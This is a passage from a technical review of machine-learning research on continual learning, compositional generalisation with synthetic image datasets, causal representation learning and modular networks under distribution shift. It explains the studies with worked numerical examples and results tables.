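The rate depends on the type of loss and on how researchers measure change. For strongly convex losses, such as squared error in many linear models, a learner with noisy gradients can achieve a lower regret, of order √(VT). Chen, Wang and Wang (2017), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under L_{p,q}-Variation Measures*, extend the bounds to measures that give less weight to changes confined to a short time or a small part of the input space.

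The guarantees require a good estimate of V, which a hospital would have to guess. They also require convex loss functions, which neural networks do not have.

### Forgetting under a limit on computation

Researchers most often evaluate continual learning by a model's accuracy on the tasks it has already seen. Kumar and colleagues propose to count every prediction once, at the time the learner makes it. The goal is to maximise the long-run average reward,

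(1/T) Σ E[R_t] as T grows, subject to a limit on computation per step,

where the reward R_t can be accuracy or the log-probability that the learner gave to the correct answer. Under this objective, forgetting costs nothing if the information never becomes useful again. Forgetting information that does recur costs little if the learner can relearn it quickly.

Forgetting can be optimal because computation is limited. A learner with unlimited computation and memory could retrain on its entire history after every new case and give old data exactly the right weight, but a limited learner has to choose what to keep.

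This can be so even when the world doesn't change. Kumar and colleagues consider a sequence of bits in which each bit differs from the last with a fixed but unknown probability p, which is 0.9 with probability two thirds and 0.2 otherwise. A learner with enough memory can work out which value is correct, and in the long run it predicts the next bit correctly 87% of the time on average. With only one bit of memory, the best strategy is to store the latest bit and always predict a change, which is right 67% of the time. Because this learner overwrites its memory at every step, it never finds out what p is.

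Kumar and colleagues also prove that, for a learner that makes the best use of what it stores, the excess error is exactly the sum of two kinds of missing information:

- forgetting: information about the future that the learner had before an update and that neither its new memory nor later data contain
- *implasticity*: information about the future in a new observation that the learner failed to take in and that later data do not repeat

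They illustrate this with a drifting number and the rule U ← U + α(Y − U), with U stored at limited precision. Over most of the range, a larger α increases forgetting and reduces implasticity. The best α is smaller when the number drifts more slowly, and it does not depend on the amount of memory. The proof leaves out the difficulties of training a neural network on changing data, so real networks can lose more than it implies.

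Some experiments with neural networks show a similar optimum. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) varies a setting that acts as a memory window over a sequence of 100 tasks. The network forgets too much when the window is short and becomes rigid when it is long. Intermediate values work best. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that moderate forgetting makes deep learning more efficient even when the data distribution does not change.

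### Joint against independent learning

*To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same objective to compare two extreme learners. It divides time into tasks, periods in which the data distribution stays fixed, and assumes that the learner knows when each task begins. The *joint learner* trains on a mixture of all data so far, like replay with unlimited storage, and carries its weights from task to task. The *independent learner* trains only on the current task and resets its weights at the start of each one. Both make the same number of updates with the same batch size. The comparison ignores the space needed to store old data.

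Two quantities determine which learner has the lower average error during a task. *Instability* is the joint learner's error minus the independent learner's error once both have finished learning the task. It is positive if the joint learner's compromise between tasks leaves it permanently worse on the current one. *Transient error* is the average amount by which a learner's error exceeds its own final level during the task, so it measures the cost of getting there. The joint learner's advantage is exactly

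−(instability) + (independent learner's transient error) − (joint learner's transient error).

The joint learner usually has a head start, but a head start matters less in a longer task. If instability is positive on average and both learners converge, there is a *critical task duration* beyond which the independent learner does better:

N = (difference in total transient error) / (instability).

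Suppose that learning a task adds a total excess error of 120 over all steps for the independent learner and 20 for the joint learner. If instability is 0.05, the critical duration is (120 − 20)/0.05 = 2,000 steps. The joint learner's average error is 0.05 lower than the independent learner's in tasks of 1,000 steps and 0.025 higher in tasks of 4,000 steps. If instability is zero or negative, the theorem gives no duration at which remembering becomes harmful.

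Lanzillota and colleagues tested this on two sequences of image-classification tasks and one of robot-control tasks. CLEAR consists of photographs from 2004 to 2014 in ten classes whose appearance changes gradually. MD5 is a sequence of five unrelated image datasets, and MT10 consists of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, ordered here from easy to hard.

| Sequence | Measure | Independent learner | Joint learner |
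|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | Accuracy | 46.5% | 68.1% |
| MD5 | Accuracy | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| MT10 | Success rate | 51.4% | 27.4% |

These averages cover each whole task, including the start, when the independent learner knows nothing. On CLEAR, giving both learners four times as many steps per task raised the independent learner's accuracy to 64.1% and the joint learner's to 73.2%, which narrowed the gap from 21.6 points to about 9. The two learners' final errors were then practically equal, and the joint learner's remaining advantage came from learning each task faster. According to the theory, this advantage shrinks towards zero without reversing.

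The results for MD5 and MT10 depend heavily on the scoring, which counts only performance on the current task. When tasks are equally long, only a fifth of the joint learner's training data on the fifth task comes from that task, while the independent learner uses all of its updates for it. The joint learner gets no credit for what it can still do on the first four.

Lanzillota and colleagues also varied instability by altering CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. In one version, each task shuffled the pixels in a central patch. In the other, each task reassigned some of the labels at random. Instability was higher with reassigned labels, as expected, because no single classifier can be right in every task when the same image has different correct labels in different tasks. Stronger changes of either kind reduced the joint learner's advantage, which also declined with task length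 roughly as 1/N, as the formula predicts.

The independent learner resets its weights, which makes it a weak baseline on gradually changing data. Fine-tuning, which keeps the weights and trains only on new data, would be a more practical baseline. Lanzillota and colleagues left that comparison on these benchmarks to future work, so the large advantage on CLEAR may come from the remembered data, the retained weights or both.

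### Three kinds of drift

How much a learner should remember depends on how the tasks change over time. Lanzillota and colleagues analyse tasks whose error is a quadratic function of the weights, so each task has one best setting. They classify environments by how far this setting tends to move from its starting point after k tasks, and ask how many recent tasks a learner should train on.

| Kind of drift | Expected squared distance after k tasks | Best memory window |
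|---|---|---|
| Bounded: tasks vary within a fixed region | Constant | All tasks so far |
| Diffusive: tasks take a random walk | Proportional to k | More than one task, but a limited number |
| Linear: tasks keep moving in one direction | Proportional to k² | The current task only |

Similar differences appear when a learner averages noisy weekly estimates. If severity varies independently around a fixed level with variance 1, instead of taking a random walk, the error is 1 + 9/W, so a longer window is always better. If severity rises by 1 every week, the error is 10/W + (W − 1)²/4, which is lowest at W = 3. The theorem's best window for linear drift is even shorter because the theorem describes the limit after many tasks, and because old tasks mainly reduce the time needed to learn the next task, whereas old weekly estimates reduce noise.

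The best window therefore also depends on how long each task lasts. In simulations of a random walk, it was 173 tasks when each task lasted one training step, 17 at 10 steps, 2 at 100, and 1 at 1,000. With the best window, the learner matched or beat both the joint and the independent learner at every task length.

The best window depends on the learner's step size as well as on the data. In one simulation, two networks could represent exactly the same functions but had differently scaled weights, and their instability differed by several orders of magnitude.

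For the random walk, the critical task duration after many tasks does not depend on the overall size of the movements. Larger movements make old data more misleading, but they also make it harder to start again. This result is partly due to the choice of comparison, because the independent learner always restarts from the same place while the target moves further and further from it.

The proofs cover quadratic errors, and the experiments support but do not prove that deep networks behave similarly. A window that suits one kind of drift can also become unsuitable when the drift changes. Lanzillota and colleagues therefore treat the choice of training data as a prediction about the future. Training on all the data amounts to predicting that future tasks will resemble the whole past, while training on only the current task amounts to predicting that older data will be uninformative. They propose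 learning this prediction from the data, but they analyse only the window version.

### When old knowledge is worth keeping

A long memory is most clearly useful when conditions recur. Suppose a disease looks different in winter and summer, and each season lasts 25 weeks. A learner that averages the last 25 weeks begins every winter with only summer data. One that keeps a separate average for each season has 250 winter estimates after ten years. If the winter level is the same every year and the noise variance is 10, its error is 10/250 = 0.04. Pooling all the data would not achieve this, because it would mix the two seasons. The learner has to recognise which season it is in and have enough capacity to store both patterns. Kumar and colleagues point out that a network too small to do so may do best to relearn each pattern when it returns.

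Relearning is a poor substitute for memory when errors made along the way cause serious harm. The paper's example is a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language and relearns it for a year-long project, where a slow first week does little harm. But a diagnostic model that has forgotten a rare disease would misdiagnose patients who have it until the model had relearned it from new labelled cases. The average error rate would barely change. If one patient in 10,000 has the disease, forgetting it completely adds at most 0.01 percentage points.

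Lanzillota and colleagues accept that fairness, worst-case performance or coverage of all earlier tasks can justify a different objective, and that joint training is still the right standard when remembering is itself the goal. They prove that retaining everything is not always optimal, but not that it is usually harmful.

Storing old data is also a separate decision from training on them. Kumar and colleagues note that many large applications are limited by computation rather than disk space. A hospital can therefore train its current model on recent patients and still keep the older records in case the old conditions return.

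## Experiments with images whose hidden factors are known

The theorems about recombination assume a generator of a particular form and a model that fits its training data perfectly. Trained networks meet these conditions only roughly, so researchers also test directly whether the networks can handle new combinations of factors. Most of these tests use images that a graphics program draws from factor values the researchers chose. The researchers therefore know every factor's value, and they can leave particular combinations out of training and test the model on those.

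Three image datasets recur in these experiments. dSprites contains black-and-white pictures of a square, an ellipse or a heart that varies in size, rotation and position. 3DShapes shows a coloured solid in a coloured room and has six factors. MPI3D has seven factors and includes real photographs as well as rendered images.

### Finding where the error arises

In these tests, the encoder's code goes either to a decoder, which redraws the image, or to a predictor, which estimates a property of the image. A shift in the data can affect the encoder and the predictor differently. Suppose a hospital has thousands of scans from a new scanner but diagnoses only for scans from the old one. The encoder can be trained on all the scans, but the predictor can be trained only on those with diagnoses, so scans from the new scanner are new only to the predictor. On the new scanner's first day, when neither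 part has been trained on its scans, the images are new to both.

Two checks help to show whether the error comes from the encoder or the predictor. One replaces the encoder's output with the true factor values, so any remaining error comes from the predictor. The other freezes the encoder and trains a new predictor on labelled examples of the changed images. If accuracy recovers, the encoder's output still contained the information and only the old predictor caused the error. If it doesn't, the encoder has lost the information or made it hard to extract.

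In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues applied the first check to questions about rendered scenes. One of their three simulated worlds, CLEVRTex, has 192 kinds of object, which differ in shape, size and material. They trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of these kinds and reserved another 20% for testing. A large enough predictor given the objects' true properties answered nearly every question about familiar kinds correctly. On the reserved kinds, its accuracy was still almost 100% after training on the largest set, but it had trouble reaching 80% after training on the smallest. So even with a perfect code, a predictor needs varied training examples to handle new combinations reliably.

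### Disentangled codes and missing squares

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested whether disentangled codes help a model reconstruct images with combinations of factors it has never seen. They trained six versions of the variational autoencoder, with different penalties to encourage disentanglement, on dSprites and 3DShapes, and evaluated them at three levels of difficulty.

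| Test | What training on dSprites left out | Share of images left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all the factors | Ellipses in one corner, within one range of sizes and rotations | 1 in 243 | All models redrew them |
| Every image with a certain pair of values | Squares in the right half | 1 in 6 | All models failed |
| Values outside the training range | Everything in the right half | 1 in 2 | All models failed |

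The models differed widely in how disentangled their codes were, but this affected only how they failed a test, not whether they passed it. Given a square on the right, the more disentangled models tended to draw the most similar shape they had seen there, while the others tended to draw a blob in the correct place. Passing the easy test is weak evidence of recombination, since a model can do so by interpolating between very similar training images.

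A decoder that received the true factor values also failed to draw the missing squares. The additive formula that derived 100 images from 19 shows why this task is hard. It would construct the missing image as

(square on the left) + (ellipse on the right) − (ellipse on the left).

The resulting image has an ellipse on the right and, on the left, what remains after subtracting an ellipse from a square. The correct rule is to move the square, but the training images do not force a flexible decoder to learn it. This failure does not contradict the theorems for additive decoders, because the effects of a single object's shape and position are not additive.

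A year later, in *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) asked whether the encoder fails as well. They first needed reliably disentangled codes, which training on unlabelled images does not provide. They therefore gave their models two images and an instruction to replace one property of the first with that of the second, for example to change the shape but keep the position. The resulting codes typically scored above 0.95 out of 1 for disentanglement.

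The encoders nevertheless misplaced the missing combinations. On dSprites and 3DShapes, the codes for unseen images shifted towards those for familiar ones, and the redrawn images usually had the correct position or colour but the wrong shape. The shift was smaller on MPI3D but still consistent. Watters and colleagues had earlier found that disentangled encoders place new combinations correctly, but their images had only two factors.

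Other architectures have the same problem. Schott and colleagues tested 17 learning approaches, and Montero and colleagues summarise the results as moderate success on some artificial datasets, such as 3DShapes, and a sharp drop on more realistic images and harder tests. Together, these studies are strong evidence that a disentangled code is not enough for recombination, but weaker evidence about what a large encoder could do after training on far more varied images.

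### One changed object or a changed scene

Object-centric models give each object its own slot, so a change to one object should leave the codes of the others unchanged. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) tested this and two related hypotheses in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* by training 250 models on five datasets of rendered scenes. On each dataset, they trained four object-centric methods, including slot attention, with ten random seeds each, and two ordinary variational autoencoders with five seeds each.

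| Hypothesis | Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to separate objects without labels helps with later tasks | None | Held |
| A change to one object does not affect the codes of the others | One object gets a new colour, texture or shape | Largely held |
| The models withstand changes to the whole scene | A grey square hides part of the image, the image is cropped, or there are more objects | Held only in part |

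For the first hypothesis, the later task was to predict each object's properties from the frozen code. Models that separated the objects more accurately also predicted their properties better. The ordinary autoencoders usually did worse, though not always by much, so their codes contained at least some of the same information in a form that was harder to use.

When one object changed, the models generally still divided the image correctly, although a new texture, taken from Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, sometimes caused a moderate decline. Predictions for the unchanged objects stayed almost as accurate as before, but those for the changed object often became much worse. Slots therefore help with tasks that concern the other objects, but a diagnosis may depend on the part of the image that has changed.

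Changes to the whole scene had less uniform effects. Hiding part of the image or adding objects made the model only slightly worse at separating objects, while cropping often made it much worse. In many cases, predictions of object properties became substantially less accurate even when the model still separated the objects fairly well.

Dittadi and colleagues also applied the second check, training new predictors on the changed images. This did not significantly improve predictions when a single object had changed, and it helped only slightly when the whole scene had changed. The main fault was therefore in the encoder, which had to process images unlike any in its training. A hospital whose encoder had this fault could not solve the problem by labelling some new scans and refitting only the last stage of its model.

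### Slots against general pretrained encoders

Someone building an image model today can start from a general encoder such as DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images, so a small autoencoder is no longer the relevant baseline. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports that a simple object-centric model was better than an ordinary autoencoder at redrawing a single object with unfamiliar combinations of properties. That advantage may not hold against a general encoder.

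Kapl and colleagues made the comparison using the questions about rendered scenes. DINOv2 describes an image with 256 vectors, most of which would be redundant in a scene of three to six objects. Its object-centric counterpart uses slot attention to compress them into seven slots. Because longer descriptions take more computation to process, the researchers also trained a layer that reduces DINOv2's output to seven vectors without slot attention. The table gives the accuracy on reserved kinds of object in CLEVRTex.

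| Predictor | Kinds of object in training | DINOv2, 256 vectors | DINOv2, reduced to 7 | 7 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 69.5% | 68.3% | 76.5% |
| Small | 40% | 58.8% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Small | 20% | 50.0% | 47.7% | 55.6% |
| Larger | 80% | 85.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Larger | 40% | 70.3% | 67.9% | 73.3% |
| Larger | 20% | 55.4% | 53.7% | 55.5% |

Slots were clearly better with a small predictor. With a larger one, the full DINOv2 output was ahead when the training data were varied, and slots had almost no advantage when the data were least varied. CLEVRTex was also the world most favourable to slots. In the other two, slots with the larger predictor scored between 3.5 points below and 0.4 points above the full DINOv2 output.

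The evidence for slots is stronger when the representations are the same size. The seven slots beat the seven reduced vectors in 16 of 18 comparisons, which covered three worlds, two predictors and three levels of variety. On easier tasks, more computation could make up the difference. In the easiest version of the Super-CLEVR world, the full DINOv2 output needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the slots, and ended 3.5 points ahead after using three times as much.

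These comparisons count only the computation used to train the predictor. Unlike DINOv2, the slot encoder had already trained on unlabelled images from the benchmark, separately for each level of variety, which may explain some of its advantage. DINOv2 may also have had an advantage, because nobody controlled which combinations appeared in its original training images. Those images may have included some of the reserved combinations, which the predictor had not been trained on.

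The variety of the training data mattered more than either choice of encoder. Nearly all models did at least as well after about 16,000 images from the most varied training set as after 40,000 from the middle one. Less variety raised accuracy on familiar kinds of object, because there were fewer to learn, but lowered it on new kinds. A developer who looked only at accuracy on familiar kinds would prefer the training set that gave worse results on new ones.

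### Recognising an action on a new object

Causal representation learning also aims to find variables that can be changed separately. *Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built around such changes. The model receives images of a scene before and after an action, such as opening a door, and has to identify the action. The benchmark has 100,000 simulated pairs of images, covering seven actions and 24 types of object, and 2,632 pairs from real videos of people in kitchens.

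The benchmark has two kinds of shift. A *compositional shift* pairs familiar actions and objects in new ways, and a *systematic shift* introduces new classes of object. An ordinary network can do well in training by recognising the object and predicting the action people usually perform with it, much as a network can rely on colour in Colored MNIST. The network did use this shortcut, as shown by a second classifier that could identify the object from the network's internal code for the action with about 87% accuracy.

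Two penalties reduced this dependence. The first trained the network to make the object unrecognisable from the action code. It raised accuracy on new pairings from 36% to 41%, but it requires knowing in advance which feature is misleading and having labels for it. The second penalised changes in parts of the code that the action should leave alone. It reached 47%, but someone has to specify which parts each action may affect. The standard deviations between runs were 13 to 18 percentage points, so the exact differences are uncertain.

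Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, found a much more effective method that needs neither kind of extra label. It represents the action by the difference between two codes,

δ = φ(image after) − φ(image before),

and uses only δ to name the action. Suppose that the first coordinate of the code describes the object and the second how far it is open. A fridge might go from (7, 0) to (7, 1) and a drawer from (3, 0) to (3, 1). In both cases δ = (0, 1), and the object has cancelled out. Training also pulls together the differences that belong to the same action and penalises differences with many nonzero coordinates.

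| Test | Ordinary training, in-domain | Ordinary training, out-of-domain | Best earlier method with learned structure, out-of-domain | Difference of codes, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulated object, new pairings | 96% | 36% | 47% | 95% |
| One simulated object, new classes | 94% | 48% | 54% | 75% |
| Several simulated objects, new classes | 83% | 30% | 21% | 48% |
| Real kitchens, new classes | 42% | 17% | 27% | 34% |

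The last column gives the best result from three pretrained encoders for each test, so it is slightly optimistic. The earlier methods mostly used a smaller encoder, which affects the comparison. On new classes with one object, a larger encoder did not help ordinary training, which reached 47%. Naming the action from the difference between codes raised this to 67%, pulling together examples of the same action raised it to 73%, and penalizing nonzero coordinates raised it to 75%. With the smaller encoder, however, the method reached only 45%, while the best earlier method reached 54%. That check used a smaller part of the data, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the method needs to start from a good encoder.

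Another possible reason for the very high score on new pairings is that the model could reverse a change it had seen in training. Swapping the two images reverses the sign of δ, and the learned codes for opening and closing pointed in exactly opposite directions. If the model had trained on closing a drawer, it could therefore get the right answer when tested on opening one. It could not do this for an object from a new class, which would explain part of the gap between 95% and 75%.

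Slots did poorly in the scenes with several objects. The best way of matching slots between the two images reached 21% accuracy on new classes, compared with 30% for the ordinary network, although the slot encoder was frozen while the ordinary network could adapt. The slot encoder's blurry reconstructions show that it had not learned the scenes well. Accuracy rose to 42% when the researchers instead used the simulator's true outline of the affected object to direct the network's attention, so knowing the structure helped, but the slot method could not find it reliably.

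On the real kitchen images, accuracy was 17% with the ordinary network, 24% with CLIP, a general encoder, and 27% with a method that matches groups of image regions and uses another encoder trained on internet data. Most of the improvement over the ordinary network can therefore come from broad pretraining. The 34% for the difference of codes may not be directly comparable, because Alimisis and Diou kept only pairs in which an automatic detector clearly found the object, while the other scores come from the original benchmark paper. They consider even their own accuracy too low for real use.

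### What simulated images leave out

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether a method has found the right factors, which accuracy does not show. It uses about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 simulated scenes, including physical experiments, robots and traffic. Its main measure matches each true factor with one coordinate of the code and averages the strengths of the correlations within these pairs, so a perfect score is 1.

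In three simple physical scenes, such as a ball on a slope, a network trained on the true factor values scored 0.99. Four causal methods were not given these values, and the best of them scored 0.58, while the others scored between 0.26 and 0.43. For three of the four, the code as a whole predicted the relevant factors with an average R² of at least 0.84, so these methods had kept the information but mixed the factors together.

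The scenes did not satisfy all the methods' assumptions. For example, the best method needs more than the four domains these scenes offered, and its score rose clearly when the researchers rendered a version of one scene with enough domains. Incorrect domain labels were more harmful than too few domains. In a test on images of people in rooms, incorrect labels reduced the method's R² to −6.8, far worse than always predicting the average. Researchers can run such tests with a simulator because it lets them satisfy or violate one assumption at a time. CausalVerse does not test whether better recovery of the factors leads to more accurate predictions after a shift.

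Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack natural noise, such as variation between sensors. Such noise can determine whether a method works at all. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) found this in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, using the light tunnel on which Kostin and colleagues' procedure was also tested. They set the brightness of the tunnel's red, green and blue lamps and the angles of its two polarising filters, then tested whether a method could recover these five settings from camera images. One method's correlation score was 0.89 on simulated images of the tunnel but only 0.29 on real ones, although the two kinds looked very similar. The simulator always produces the same image from the same settings, while the real lamp flickers and the camera adds noise.

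The two other methods largely failed on the simulated images too, despite an extensive search for good settings and help from the developers of one of the methods, so realism was not the only obstacle. A network trained with the true values of the hidden factors as labels recovered them reliably from the real images, which shows that those images contained the necessary information.

Simulated scenes also tend to have simpler relations between factors. In the five datasets that Dittadi and colleagues used, an object's properties are independent of one another and of the other objects. Factors in real images are often correlated, so a model can come to rely on spurious features. Older patients, for instance, may more often lie down for an X-ray. In *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, Dittadi (2023) criticises earlier work on disentanglement for relying largely on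 toy datasets. Dittadi, Träuble and others therefore used images of a robotic system and tested how pretrained codes affect its control, first in altered simulations and then in the real world.

The most basic difference between simulated and natural images is that natural images come without a list of factors. In a simulator, researchers know whether a test image is a new combination of familiar values, like a square on the right, or contains a value outside the training range. Learning structure is meant to help only with new combinations, but nobody can tell with certainty which kind of change an X-ray from a new hospital contains. The simulated tests also don't show how often either kind occurs in practice.

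## Does causal or modular structure make adaptation faster?

When a model fails on changed data, the structure it has already learned might make retraining faster. The argument relies on the *sparse mechanism shift hypothesis*. According to *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, small changes in a distribution tend to be sparse or local in the causal factorisation, so they usually do not affect every mechanism at once. If so, a model with a separate part for each mechanism would have to relearn only the affected parts, which should take fewer examples.

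The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis may be false for a given change, because many things can change at once. For example, the hospitals that Zech and colleagues compared differed in age, prevalence and labelling. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) proves that sparse changes can reveal causal structure, but warns that sparsity is hard to verify. A single change can also look like many if it affects an unrecorded variable. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) therefore treats variables that repeatedly change together as a sign of a hidden common cause.

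### One probability to relearn, or three

In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) tested the argument on two variables, A and B, where A causes B. One model stores P(A) and P(B|A), and the other stores P(B) and P(A|B). Both can describe any joint distribution of A and B, so they fit the original data equally well.

Suppose that A is exposure to an infection and B is disease, and that exposure rises from 50% to 90% of the population.

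| Model | Stored probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | Exposure | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| A→B | Disease, if exposed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A→B | Disease, if not exposed | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B→A | Disease | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| B→A | Exposure, if diseased | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| B→A | Exposure, if not diseased | 0.20 | 0.69 |

When each variable has two possible values, the causal model has one parameter to relearn and the other model has three. With N possible values, the counts are N − 1 and N² − 1, or 9 and 99 for N = 10. Bengio and colleagues argue that the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters that have to change.

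In each of 10,000 simulations with N = 10, P(A) was changed and both models were updated one example at a time. The causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and after enough data both models were equally good.

Bengio and colleagues then used this difference to infer the direction of causation. Let p be the learner's belief that A causes B, and let L be the probability that a model gave to the new examples while it was learning from them. A model that adapts faster has a higher L. After each change in the distribution, the learner adjusts p to reduce

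−log[p·L(A→B) + (1 − p)·L(B→A)].

p started at 0.5 and approached 1 within 500 changes, for both N = 10 and N = 100. In another simulation, the learner saw only rotated mixtures of A and B, which created the same ambiguity that makes it impossible to identify Gaussian factors from unlabelled images. The learner recovered the rotation from adaptation speed alone, although it had only one angle to find.

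### When the wrong model adapts faster

Counting parameters does not prove that the causal model is faster. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out that the usual guarantees for stochastic gradient descent depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many there are. After T examples, the expected excess error is at most

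(δ/c + c·G²)/(2√T),

where δ is the squared distance between the old and the new parameters, c sets the step size and G limits the size of the gradients. Only δ differs between the two models.

The models in this analysis store probabilities as logarithmic scores, which are log-odds for a yes-or-no variable. When exposure rises from 50% to 90%, its odds rise ninefold, from 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, the odds of exposure also rise ninefold among the diseased (from 4 to 36) and among the healthy (from 0.25 to 2.25). The B→A model therefore has to change its log-odds of exposure by the same amount for both groups, and also correct the disease rate. Le Priol and colleagues prove that when the variables have N values, the squared distance this model's scores must move is at least N times that of the causal model.

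The result can reverse if the change affects B instead. Suppose that 90% of people now fall ill whether or not they were exposed. The causal model has to move both of its disease probabilities to 0.9. The B→A model moves its single disease probability to 0.9 and both exposure probabilities to 0.5. Adding up the squared changes in log-odds gives:

| Change | Causal model (A→B) | B→A model |
|---|---|---|
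| Exposure rises to 90% | 4.8 | 10.7 |
| Disease rises to 90%, regardless of exposure | 13.5 | 8.7 |

In general, the causal model starts closer after such a change only if the new distribution of B is near a certain point that depends on the old distribution. In simulations with N = 20 and probabilities drawn the way Bengio and colleagues had drawn them, the B→A model started closer and adapted faster.

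A change can also be sparser than either of these. If A and B each have 20 values and the probabilities of B change for only one value of A, the causal model has to relearn 19 free parameters, while the other model may have to relearn all 399. Yet the two distances are similar, and the causal model had no significant advantage in the simulations.

The results also depend on how the simulations draw their random probabilities. In the original simulations, the effect tended to be spread more evenly over its values than the cause. With N = 10, this difference alone would be enough to identify the direction of causation about 99.9% of the time, without any change in the distribution. When Le Priol and colleagues removed this asymmetry, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect. Over equal numbers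 of both kinds of change, the causal model was faster on average with the original probabilities but not with the symmetric ones. Inferring causation from adaptation speed is therefore risky unless one knows that most changes affect causes.

### Larger causal models

*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to 10 and 20 variables. Every model had one small network per variable, trained to predict that variable from others. The models differed mainly in which inputs each network could use: all other variables, only its variable's direct causes, only its direct effects, or both.

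After a change to one variable, the models with restricted inputs adapted considerably faster than those that used every input. But the causal model was only slightly faster than the other restricted models, so much of the gain seems to come from having fewer inputs, and less from having the right causal direction. The causal model's updates were concentrated in the network for the changed variable, as the hypothesis predicts. With few new examples, updating only that network helped further.

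These conditions favoured causal models. The data were synthetic, the models received the causal variables directly, and there were no hidden confounders. Each change affected exactly one mechanism, so the experiment assumed sparse shifts and measured their effects.

### Networks that have to find their own modules

In most applications, nobody can specify in advance how a network should divide a task into mechanisms. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) studied whether training finds the right division. In one task, the network received two numbers and the label of a rule, and each rule combined the numbers with different weights. A network with exactly one module per rule did clearly better than an undivided one when there were many rules, but not when there were few. Networks that had to learn the division did only slightly better than undivided ones. Some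 of their modules were never active, while others handled several rules.

*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that reads a sequence with several small recurrent modules, each with its own memory. At every step, the modules compete for the input, and only the winners, perhaps four of six, update their memories. The winners can also read the memories of the other modules, which stay unchanged.

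This helped with some new combinations. One task was to remember a short sequence through a blank period, which lasted 50 steps in training and 200 in the test. The modular network still made no errors, while an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) failed badly and a transformer made some errors. In another task, the networks learned to read handwritten digits pixel by pixel from images of 14 by 14 pixels. On images of 24 by 24 pixels, the modular network reached 38% accuracy with four active modules but only 22% with five, compared with 28% for the best alternative. A modular network trained on videos of four bouncing balls also predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did.

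In all these tests, the network received no further training after the change. The results are evidence that modules can help with recombination, but they do not measure how quickly a network relearns.

### Reusing old modules and adding new ones

Modules are also used in continual learning. A network that keeps separate parameters for each task forgets nothing, but it can't use old knowledge to learn a new task faster. Modular methods are designed to make this possible by choosing, for each new task, which stored modules to reuse and where to add new ones.

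The difficulty is the number of ways to combine modules. A network with five layers, ten stored modules for each layer and the option of adding a new one has 11⁵ = 161,051 combinations, and evaluating one normally means training it. *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato, 2020) uses information about the task to narrow the search. Its method was competitive on standard benchmarks and better than others on harder ones that the paper introduced to test transfer and long sequences of tasks. *A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning* (Valkov, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) estimates the quality of a combination with a probabilistic model that takes little compute, and reports better results than earlier modular methods on long sequences. *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (2021) removes the need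 to specify the task at test time.

These results support reuse when later tasks share parts with earlier ones. Benchmarks built to measure transfer include such tasks by design, so they don't show how often real changes in data allow reuse.

### Experts and adapters in language models

Many large language models are already modular in a sense. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a small network called a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Group then Scale* (2025) compares such a model with an undivided one when both learn four new languages after an initial 18. On old languages with little or moderate training data, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose by 2.0 in the undivided model but only 0.7 in the modular one. The modular model also learned the new languages better. These benefits appeared on natural text, but the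 researchers divided the model by groups of languages, which they knew in advance.

Dividing a model into experts does not by itself prevent forgetting. *SAME* (2026) attributes forgetting to the router sending old inputs to different experts and to changes in the experts themselves. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) adds the attention layers as another cause. Freezing old experts and adding new ones for each task protects the old knowledge, but *CoPre-MoE* (2026) points out that separately trained experts then learn overlapping functions. *CP-MoE* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a temporary expert to guide how new knowledge is added to the permanent ones, and reports less forgetting and better performance on unseen language tasks.

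An *adapter* is a smaller kind of module. The most common type, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + sBA, where s is a scaling factor. People share thousands of these adapters online, so combining them for new tasks is appealing.

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether adapters can combine knowledge. One adapter learned who is married to whom, and another learned where the spouses live. With both adapters, models correctly answered fewer than 10% of questions about where a person's spouse lives. For a simplified one-layer transformer, they prove that adding two such adapters produces a mixture of the two stored answers, instead of looking up the first and using it to find the second. Models did well only with an adapter trained on the combined question itself, and not always then.

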